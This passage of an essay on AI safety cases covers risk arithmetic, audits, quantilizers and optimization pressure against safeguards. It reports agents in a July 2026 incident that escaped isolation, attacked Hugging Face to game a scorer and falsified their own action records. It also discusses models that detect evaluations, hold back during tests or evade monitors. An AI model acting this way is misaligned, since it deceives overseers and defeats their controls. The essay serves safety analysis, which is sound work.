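This treats the attempts as independent, but an agent might learn from failures that nobody noticed. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest giving it some practice attempts before measuring its success rate. Many agents acting at once could also succeed before staff had time to respond, which is one reason for the sixth step.

### A short case for the company's agent

Suppose the developer wants to show that the agent meets the company's limit of a 1% chance a year of losing data beyond recovery. The developer considers accidents and deliberate sabotage separately and offers five subclaims:

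| Subclaim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| At most one action in 10 million would accidentally destroy live data | 30 million simulated actions without a failure | The simulated requests resemble real ones, and the catastrophe detector recognizes every failure |
| The AI monitor misses at most 1% of these actions | It caught all 300 in a test | Real cases are no harder to recognize than the test cases |
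| The offline backup fails at most 1% of the time | 300 successful restorations | Staff go on making backups in the same way |
| At most 1% of each layer's failures have a cause that defeats both layers | A search for shared causes | The search missed nothing important |
| There is at most a 0.135% chance that the agent can hide serious sabotage | Tests put its time horizon at a quarter of the danger level | The agent did not hold back, and errors in the tests follow a bell curve |

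In Clymer's terms, the first subclaim belongs to a trustworthiness argument, the next three to a control argument, and the last to an inability argument.

The agent takes 365 million actions a year, so it would try to destroy live data about 36.5 times a year. The formula for a shared cause gives about a 0.02% chance that both layers fail on any one attempt, so the chance of an accidental loss in a year is 0.72%. To be cautious, the developer assumes that an agent able to hide sabotage will certainly commit it, which adds 0.135 percentage points and brings the total to about 0.86%, just within the limit.

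The fourth subclaim has the least evidence behind it and a large effect on the result. If 10% of each layer's failures had a shared cause, the chance of an accidental loss would be 3.9%. The mislabeled database would be such a cause if the backup software also skipped anything labeled as a test copy.

Combining the tests also lowers confidence in the result. Each of the three clean test runs supports its bound with 95% confidence, but the confidence that all three bounds hold could be as low as 85%. To guarantee 95% confidence that all three hold, the developer would need about 41 million simulated actions and just over 400 tests of each layer. More tests would not help with the last two subclaims, which depend on the developer's judgment about things that nobody has measured.

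### When the argument itself is wrong

The figure of 0.86% is the risk if every assumption in the case is true. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for including the possibility that one of them is false. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a safety case puts the risk at one in a million, there is a 1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and the risk is 1% if it does. The total risk is

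0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001,

or one in 10,000. That is about 100 times the claimed risk, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw. If the developer improved the system until the same argument gave a risk of one in a billion, the total would fall by only about 1%. A very small claimed probability is therefore nearly meaningless without evidence that the argument is equally unlikely to be wrong.

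Serious flaws are fairly common in published science. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. The rate of serious flaws is probably higher, since many never lead to a retraction. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. AI safety researchers make mistakes too, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues did in the first version of their debate theorem.

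The problem is clearest in the most extreme claims. Before a particle collider in Geneva began operating, some people feared it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist, in a talk at Oxford, put the probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. But if there were even a one-in-a-million chance that the reasoning was flawed, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster if it was, the probability of disaster would be about 10⁻¹², which is still tiny but 10²⁸ times the claimed figure.

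One objection is that uncertainty about an argument could just as well mean that the risk is lower than claimed. Ord and colleagues agree that this is true in general, but a probability already close to zero has almost no room to fall. Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so nobody could show that a risk is small. They reply that a second, independent argument helps. In the example with a total risk of one in 10,000, suppose the developer finds another argument for the same bound, also with a 1% chance of a flaw. The chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000, and the total risk falls to about two in a million. The two arguments must not share an assumption, just as two layers of defense must not share a weakness.

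For the company's agent, suppose there is a 5% chance that the safety case is flawed, and a 20% chance of losing data within a year if it is. The total risk is 1.8%, almost twice the 1% limit. To get under the limit by checking the argument more carefully, the developer would have to reduce the chance of a flaw to about 0.7%. It may be easier to limit the damage from a flaw. If a second backup, made by a different method and held by another company, cut the chance of data loss given a flaw from 20% to 2%, the total risk would be 0.92%.

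This calculation depends on the risk if the argument is flawed, which nobody knows. Two people can accept the same evidence and still disagree about how dangerous an advanced AI system would be if that evidence were misleading. If the chance of a flaw is 1%, someone who puts that risk at 50% gets a total risk of one in 200, while someone who puts it at one in 1,000 gets about one in 90,000.

### Guarantees relative to a world model

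Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, any of which can be wrong. A computer-checked proof nearly removes the risk of error in the calculations. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse and others, describes approaches that aim for such proofs. Each proof shows that a system meets a specification of acceptable effects relative to a world model, or at least limits the probability of a violation. A third component, the verifier, produces the proof in a form that others can check.

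For the company's agent, the world model could list every database and backup and describe how each command affects them. The specification could be that every live database always has at least one readable copy. A verifier that checked whole plans before the agent carried them out could block the earlier four-day sequence, in which the agent shortens how long the company keeps backups and later deletes a database.

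But if the storage software sometimes reports a successful backup when it has saved nothing, the company can lose data even though the proof contains no mistake. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model is inadequate and an independent 1% chance of an error in the calculations. The chance that at least one is wrong is 5.95%, and a perfect verifier would reduce it only to 5%.

Critics doubt that anyone can build an adequate world model for a general-purpose AI system. Nobody has equations for how an employee will react to a persuasive email, for example, and defining harm precisely may be just as hard. Proving anything useful about a neural network with billions of weights also seems far out of reach.

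Dalrymple and his coauthors reply that a world model can be cautious instead of exact, and that a specification can forbid certain effects without capturing everything people value. The verifier could check the system's proposed actions, which are much simpler than the network that produced them. AI systems could also help write the models and proofs for people to check. But a cautious model can block harmless actions. If it treated every email as a possible leak of anything the agent had read, an agent that had seen a password could never send an email. The approach therefore looks much more practical for database commands than for a chatbot that talks to the public.

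### Criticism from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" while leaving out much of the practice. In nuclear power and aviation, engineers begin the safety case when they start the design and update it until they retire the system. Clymer and colleagues instead concentrate on the decision to deploy a finished system. Feakins and colleagues object that this makes an AI system "safe" because testers found nothing wrong. They attribute an aircraft's safety to careful engineering decisions throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds at an engine are only one part of the argument that it is safe.

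Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which the safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the developer already wanted to do. They also object to specific proposals. For example, Clymer and colleagues recommend turning parts of safety cases into fixed rules, but Feakins and colleagues consider flexibility the main reason for having them.

Clymer and colleagues also disagree with Feakins and colleagues about "risk cases". Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated the 2006 crash of a British military Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan, proposed them to make evaluators concentrate on what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues want outside experts to write a risk case against every AI safety case, as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues point out that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected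 them. This history doesn't show that using the two together would fail for AI. Someone whose job is to find flaws would directly address the largest term in Ord's formula.

The comparison with aircraft is also limited because AI developers can't calculate how a model will behave from its training plan, as engineers can calculate how far a wing will bend from its design. A record of training decisions can still reveal a flaw in a safety case. For example, if training rewarded the agent for finishing quickly and never penalized it for skipping a backup, 30 million clean simulated actions would be weaker evidence of safety.

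### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

In September 2026, after its agents had repeatedly escaped their restrictions, OpenAI proposed moving the safety case to an earlier stage, during training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a leading model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because complex new behavior emerges as models become more capable.

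According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review the document, and any of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would also be accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alarm within a set time.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not use by employees or customers. In November, OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needed a safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before release.

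Under the guidelines, staff should also record dissenting views and imagine in advance how a run might go wrong. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi considers the full list a large improvement but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also wants OpenAI to count any attempt by a model to do something harmful as an incident, even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. The earlier 2% figure for sabotage depends on a similar rule, that the company acts on the first attempt staff catch.

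### Who must be convinced and who checks

A safety case that satisfies its author may not satisfy others. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show how much confidence an outside audit provides. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and mainly assess particular systems. AAL-1 is the best of current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier developers. AAL-2 requires more access to confidential information and a broader look at the company, and the paper suggests it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

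These levels describe how thoroughly the auditors checked, not how safe the system is, so an AAL-4 audit could conclude with great confidence that a system is dangerous. In Ord's formula, a higher level lowers the chance that the argument is flawed because the company misreported or selected its evidence, but it does less to reduce the risk of mistakes that the company and its auditors both make. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to expire when its assumptions no longer hold, which could happen within days of an update.

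| Approach | Who must be convinced | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Clymer's safety cases | A regulator or an industry committee | The same body, with help from outside experts and auditors |
| Guaranteed Safe AI | Anyone who relies on the proof | Software checks the proof, and people judge the world model and specification |
| AI Assurance Levels | Users, investors, insurers and policymakers | Independent auditors with access to confidential information |
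| OpenAI's September proposal | Senior managers at the developer, each with a veto | The same managers |

Managers who can each veto a run provide less protection than their number suggests if they all want the model finished and all read the same document. OpenAI later added some outside scrutiny by signing agreements on November 16 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose assessments are to complement its safety cases. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

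Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI. They will assess whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions, whether demanding tests can provoke such behavior, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The last question affects how much weight the other answers can bear, because a lack of observed attempts is much weaker evidence if a model can plan subversion without leaving a trace in its reasoning. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable.

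By December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were calling for common standards requiring every company to show adequate safeguards before its models passed a set level of capability. The Greek technology site InfoCom reports that they did not specify who would enforce them. They proposed basing the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI has published its own models' scores, but outsiders cannot verify them because they come from the company's internal code.

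## Whether intermediate standards survive strong optimization

The safety case for the company's agent put the yearly risk of losing data at 0.86% if all its assumptions hold. Assumptions can fail by bad luck or under optimization pressure, which is a search that favors the conditions under which a safeguard or test fails. According to one argument against intermediate standards, a strong enough search leaves no standard between worst-case proof and a track record.

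### The collapse argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Every intermediate standard relies on an assumption that the developer has not proved for all situations.
2. If someone or something gains from a failure, a strong enough search will reach a situation where the assumption is false.
3. The developer can prevent this by proving that the assumption holds in every situation the search could reach, but that is a worst-case standard.
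4. Without such a proof, the developer can only trust the assumption because it has held so far, which is a typical-case standard.

The table shows how a search could defeat each standard.

| Standard | Assumption | How a search could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Tail estimate | Requests in use follow the reference distribution | Send the rare requests that cause failures |
| Bounded adversary | Attackers stay within the stated limit | Use a kind of attack that the limit does not cover |
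| Safety margin | Tests measure nearly everything the model can do | Hold back during tests |
| Layered defenses | The layers rarely fail for the same reason | Look for a weakness that they share |
| Low-stakes actions | Staff can correct errors in time | Hide the errors, or disable the correction |
| Phased release | Each stage resembles the one before | Wait for wider access |

Every intermediate standard has an assumption like these, since a standard without one would be a proof. The open questions are how strong a search has to be to make the assumption fail, and whether anyone can keep real searches weaker than that.

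### Who does the searching

A developer can search for weaknesses in a test without meaning to. Under the company's rule that an agent must complete three million trials without a failure, an agent that fails once a day on average has a 5% chance of passing. If the developer submits 20 such agents, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Training directly on the test results makes this worse, because the agent may learn to do well only on the test, for example by recognizing the simulated databases and taking care only with those.

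Outside attackers search on purpose. They can learn from each attempt and share what works, but they usually can't see the model's internals.

A strategic model searches for the right moment to misbehave without outside help, and it may have more information than its testers about which situations it will meet in use. The Alignment Research Center points out that such a model could succeed even if tests and real use looked identical. Systems usually spend longer in use than in training, so the model could misbehave at random, with a probability low enough to escape testing. If the company's agent misbehaved once in a billion actions on average, a test of three million actions would have a 0.3% chance of catching it, while the agent would have a 31% chance of misbehaving at least once over a year of use.

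A model that can recognize tests has the easier option of behaving well only in tests. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, worked with OpenAI to measure this evaluation awareness. In one experimental run, the rate at which a model showed such awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

In a simple case, a model recognizes a fraction a of the tests and always behaves well in those, so the measured failure rate is (1 − a) times the true rate. If a is 20.6%, the true rate is 1.26 times the measured one, a small error next to those in most tail estimates. If a is 99.9%, the true rate is 1,000 times the measured one. A developer must know a to correct for this, but a model may recognize a test without showing it.

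### A limit on how much a search can change

The damage from a search has a simple bound if the search can raise the probability of any situation by at most a factor k. Let D(x) be the probability of situation x in the reference distribution, Q(x) its probability after the search, and f(x) the chance that the system fails in that situation. If Q(x) ≤ k × D(x) for every x, then

Σ Q(x) f(x) ≤ k × Σ D(x) f(x) = kp,

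where p is the original failure probability. The same calculation works for a search over the system's actions, with f(x) equal to 1 for a harmful action and 0 for any other.

Best-of-n selection is a common search method with a known k. The system generates n candidate answers or plans, and a scoring program picks the highest-scoring one. It can pick a given plan only if that plan is among the n candidates, which happens with probability at most n times the plan's original probability, so k is n. If the program scores harmful plans above all others, the failure probability is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to np when np is small.

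Bits are a convenient unit for the strength of a search, and each additional bit doubles k. The bounds below are for two original failure probabilities.

| Bits of selection | k | Bound if p is one in a million | Bound if p is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001% | 0.0000001% |
| 4 | 16 | 0.0016% | 0.0000016% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | None | 0.1% |
| 30 | About 1.07 billion | None | None |

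After 20 bits of optimization, a failure probability of one in a million no longer puts any bound on the chance of failure. The actual risk can also be high, since a scoring program that ranked harmful plans highest would pick one 65% of the time. Making the original failures 1,000 times rarer allows only about ten more bits.

Even a few bits of selection can push the risk above a tight limit. In the safety case for the company's agent, the chance of an accidental loss was 0.72% a year. If the agent started choosing the best of 16 plans for every action (4 bits of selection), and the scoring program preferred plans that destroy data, that chance would rise to about 11%. With 20 bits of selection, the company would need about 300 million years of clean operation to support its 1% limit, instead of 300 years.

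k has no useful limit for an attacker who types whatever seems likely to work. If ordinary users would send a particular sentence once in 10³⁰ requests, an attacker who chooses to send it raises its probability to 1, an increase of about 100 bits. The number of attempts does not measure the strength of this search, because an attacker who understands the system may need only one.

### Quantilizers

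In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment nonprofit, proposed building the limit on k into the AI system itself. In most theoretical models, an AI agent chooses the action with the highest score. If the score is wrong about even one action, the agent may choose that action. Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, starts from a base distribution, such as the actions people would take in the same situation. It ranks these actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q.

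Any action in that top fraction becomes at most 1/q times as likely as before, and every other action becomes impossible, so k = 1/q. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announces Taylor's work, an agent that picks from the top 10% has an expected cost at most ten times that of the base distribution, and one that picks from the top 1% has an expected cost at most 100 times as high. No other strategy with the same limit on cost achieves a higher expected score.

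Suppose a company asks its agent to free disk space and scores it by the amount freed. An agent that maximizes this score deletes everything, including the live databases. If employees doing the same job would destroy live data once in a million times, an agent that picks at random from the highest-scoring 1% of their methods would destroy it at most once in 10,000 times.

The limit on harm depends on the base distribution. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's proof that nothing limits the harm from a strategy that can choose an action people would never take. Carey also shows that the guarantee holds only if there is a limit on how far the score can underrate good actions. Otherwise, only pure imitation of people has a guarantee.

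Carey tried the method on three simple video games with flawed scores. Agents trained to maximize these scores exploited them. For example, a simulated robot that earned points for leaning forward leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than these agents in all three games. In the robot game, a quantilizer that picked from the top 1% also did much better than plain imitation of human players, but in the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The quantilizers tested were neural networks that only approximated a true quantilizer, so a developer who relied on such a network would need separate evidence that its k was really 1/q.

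Repeated decisions cause a further problem, which MIRI acknowledges. Suppose a disaster requires 20 yes-or-no choices in one particular order, and people would make each choice either way with equal probability. The probability of the whole sequence is about one in a million. An agent that can double the probability of each choice can make the disaster certain. Even a limit as seemingly strict as one bit per decision allows a total of 20 bits over 20 decisions. If each harm comes from a single action, the factors do not multiply, and the expected number of failures at most doubles.

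### Limits on the average change

Developers who train language models with rewards commonly limit how far the model moves from its earlier version. They usually measure this change with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(Q(x)/D(x)) over the new model's outputs. A limit on KL divergence limits the average change, but the bound kp requires a limit on the largest change.

For rare failures, a limit on how much training can multiply any output's probability is much stricter than a limit on KL divergence. Suppose a model originally fails once in a million outputs. If training multiplies every output's probability by at most e, or about 2.7, the model fails at most about 2.7 times in a million. But if training only has to keep the KL divergence from the original model at or below 1 (ln e), it can raise the failure probability to about 9.5% and leave the other outputs almost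 unchanged.

Whether training would do this depends on the errors in the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as the true quality of an answer plus an error, and compares light-tailed errors with heavy-tailed ones. When the errors are light-tailed, extreme values are so rare that the model can reach them only by changing a great deal. Extreme values are less rare with heavy-tailed errors, so the model can raise its reward by changing only a little.

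For example, suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t². Training can raise that probability to 1/t, which adds about 1 or more to the average reward for any large t. The KL divergence is less than (ln t)/t, which is under 0.007 when t is 1,000 and under 0.00002 when t is a million. Raising the probability to 10/t instead adds about 10 or more, and the divergence is still close to zero for a large enough t. Training can therefore increase the average reward by any amount with almost no penalty, while the average quality of the model's answers hardly changes.

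Choosing only answers with very high rewards similarly yields answers no better on average than unselected ones if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed enough. Stricter selection keeps improving the answers when the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality.

Kwa and colleagues tested two small or medium-sized open reward models, programs that score a language model's answers, and found their rewards mostly consistent with light tails. An automated search for high-scoring text found only modest scores, and a language model would almost never write the text that earned them. They caution that a real reward model's errors are probably related to the quality of the answers, and that future rewards could have heavy tails. A reward with a fixed maximum would prevent this particular failure.

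They also describe a simple case in which tail risk is harder to measure. A model under a fixed KL limit can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the reward, and how extreme each exploit is. Making an exploit more extreme doesn't necessarily raise the KL divergence, so training may favor rare but severe exploits, which ordinary testing is least likely to find.

### Situations that testers cannot produce

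The methods for estimating tail risk take the reference distribution as given. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that such an estimate may be a poor guide to the risk in practice, because the situations a system meets in use can be very different from that distribution. As partial remedies, it suggests adding random noise to the training inputs, or having other AI systems modify those inputs or invent realistic dangerous ones. An estimator would then calculate the probability of failure over all the inputs this process might produce.

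Adding more noise covers more situations but makes each one less likely. In the extreme case, every possible input has the same probability, so the distribution includes every dangerous input. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a particular input of 20 tokens has a probability of about one in 10⁹⁴. If the system fails on that input alone, an attacker who sends it raises the failure probability by a factor of about 10⁹⁴, or 312 bits.

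In *Low Probability Estimation*, Hilton says the main reason to estimate tiny probabilities is that they can rise a great deal when the situation changes. A listener asked why a probability on ordinary inputs should represent the risk on adversarial ones. Hilton replied that any form of adversarial training has this problem, and wasn't sure he had fully answered the question. The bound kp partly answers it. If the failure probability p is 10⁻¹⁸, it takes almost 60 bits of selection before kp reaches 1 and the bound becomes uninformative, as long as k really has a limit.

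Neither remedy helps if a model misbehaves only on an input that testers cannot produce, such as the prime factors of RSA-2048. Until someone works out how an estimator could use the information such a model encodes about its future inputs, a tail estimate gives little protection against it.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They looked for a way to get a passing score anyway, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face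 mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

This search against a measure did not require an outside attacker or a plan to cause harm. It was also stronger than a search by one agent, because some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own scores but produced information for the group. Suppose 10,000 agents, working separately, each have a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a way around a barrier. There is a 63% chance that at least one will succeed, and if the agents can communicate, the others can then use the same method. A test of one agent would almost always miss this risk.

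During the incident, the agents also studied how to falsify records of their own actions, which people use to supervise them, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it evaluated. A safety case that assumed the records were complete and accurate would have relied on a false assumption.

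The assumption that staff can correct errors in time failed as well. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. The rule that shut down a saboteur after its first detected attempt cut the chance of successful sabotage from 63% to 2%, but it would have done nothing here until someone noticed an attempt.

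The incident does not give a failure rate for ordinary use. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes it mainly to an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Impossible tasks are also unusually likely to encourage cheating. METR's investigators examined about 1,300 records, relying heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

### What can hold a search back

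Real searches have limits, and a developer can tighten some of them. A developer that tests many versions of an agent can guard against lucky passes by requiring a longer test. With 20 versions that each fail once a day, requiring six million clean trials per version keeps the chance that any of them passes below 5%. With a million versions, which is about a 20-bit search, 17 million trials per version are enough, less than six times the original three million. A 20-bit search over situations, however, makes a failure probability of one in a million useless.

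The difference arises because the versions in this calculation can pass only by luck. The company has to draw new test cases from real use and withhold the detailed results from the developer. Otherwise, training can adapt an agent to the test, and a longer test of the same kind will not reveal the problem.

Retraining can also limit the damage from a search. When an agent's work produces unusual situations, the developer can add them to the training data, as in Christiano's argument for low-stakes actions. Suppose each round of use makes some situations up to ten times as common as in the latest training data, and retraining then brings the failure probability back to one in a million. The probability would then never exceed one in 100,000, whereas six such rounds without retraining could multiply it by a million.

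Retraining on failures depends on noticing the failures and surviving them. A single failure that disables the retraining, or destroys the only copy of the data, ends the process. It is also unclear how well retraining works against rare failures. Pessimists expect large networks to keep some bad behavior on inputs that look ordinary, however much retraining they get. Optimists reply that a network only has to stay well away from irreversible harm, which may be much easier to learn than behaving exactly as intended everywhere.

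Other assumptions are physical. If the company keeps a backup disk in a locked cabinet with no cable attached, no sequence of commands from the agent can erase it. This weakens the collapse argument, according to which any demand for proof is a return to the worst-case standard. The company still needs worst-case evidence about the cabinet, but a cabinet is far simpler than a neural network, and people can inspect it.

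Physical barriers still have weak points because people operate them. The agent might persuade an employee to connect the disk, or write unreadable backups for months before anyone tries to restore one. In the July incident, the agents' isolation depended on software they shared, so a search carried out in software could defeat it.

### Which standards weaken gradually

A bound on failure probability that grows with the number of plans an agent considers can still be useful, because the company can decide in advance how much growth it will accept and limit the number of plans accordingly. If the agent picks the best of 16 plans, its choice is at most 16 times as likely to fail as a single sampled plan. The same standard fails immediately against an attacker who knows one bad request and can send it repeatedly.

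| Standard | Gradual weakening | Sudden failure |
|---|---|---|
| Tail estimate | The system picks from a fixed number of candidates | An attacker finds an input that causes failures |
| Certified limit on input changes | None inside the limit | The attacker makes a change outside the limit |
| Red-teaming hours | Attackers spend more hours than the testers did | Someone publishes a method that works |
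| Safety margin | Capabilities grow between tests | The model holds back during tests |
| Layered defenses | One layer starts to miss more | A search finds a weakness that all the layers share |
| Cap on harm per hour | None while the cap works | The agent removes or avoids the cap |
| Phased release | Later users are slightly different from earlier ones | The model waits for wide access |

A certified radius for images and a working cap on deletions are unusual in that they hold within their limits however strong the search is, because both already allow for the worst choice. If the company can restore everything that the agent is able to delete before anyone stops it, the bound holds even if the agent uses every deletion as harmfully as possible. The cap has to run on a system that the agent cannot change.

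Layered defenses can look strong until an attacker finds a method that gets past every layer. In the earlier example with five layers and 5% of failures shared, all the layers fail together on about 0.5% of dangerous actions, so an attacker who tries 200 unrelated methods has a 63% chance of finding one that works. The attacker can then repeat that method, and the failure probability rises from 0.5% to nearly 100% until someone repairs the weakness.

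Whether a standard fails suddenly depends largely on whether an attack that works once will work again. Guessing one encryption key does not help with guessing the next, so the risk grows only in proportion to the number of guesses. However, an expert may need seven hours to find a universal jailbreak that someone else can then copy in a minute. Developers can make successful attacks harder to repeat by training a separate monitor for each customer or changing the monitors often, provided that the new monitors do not share the old weakness.
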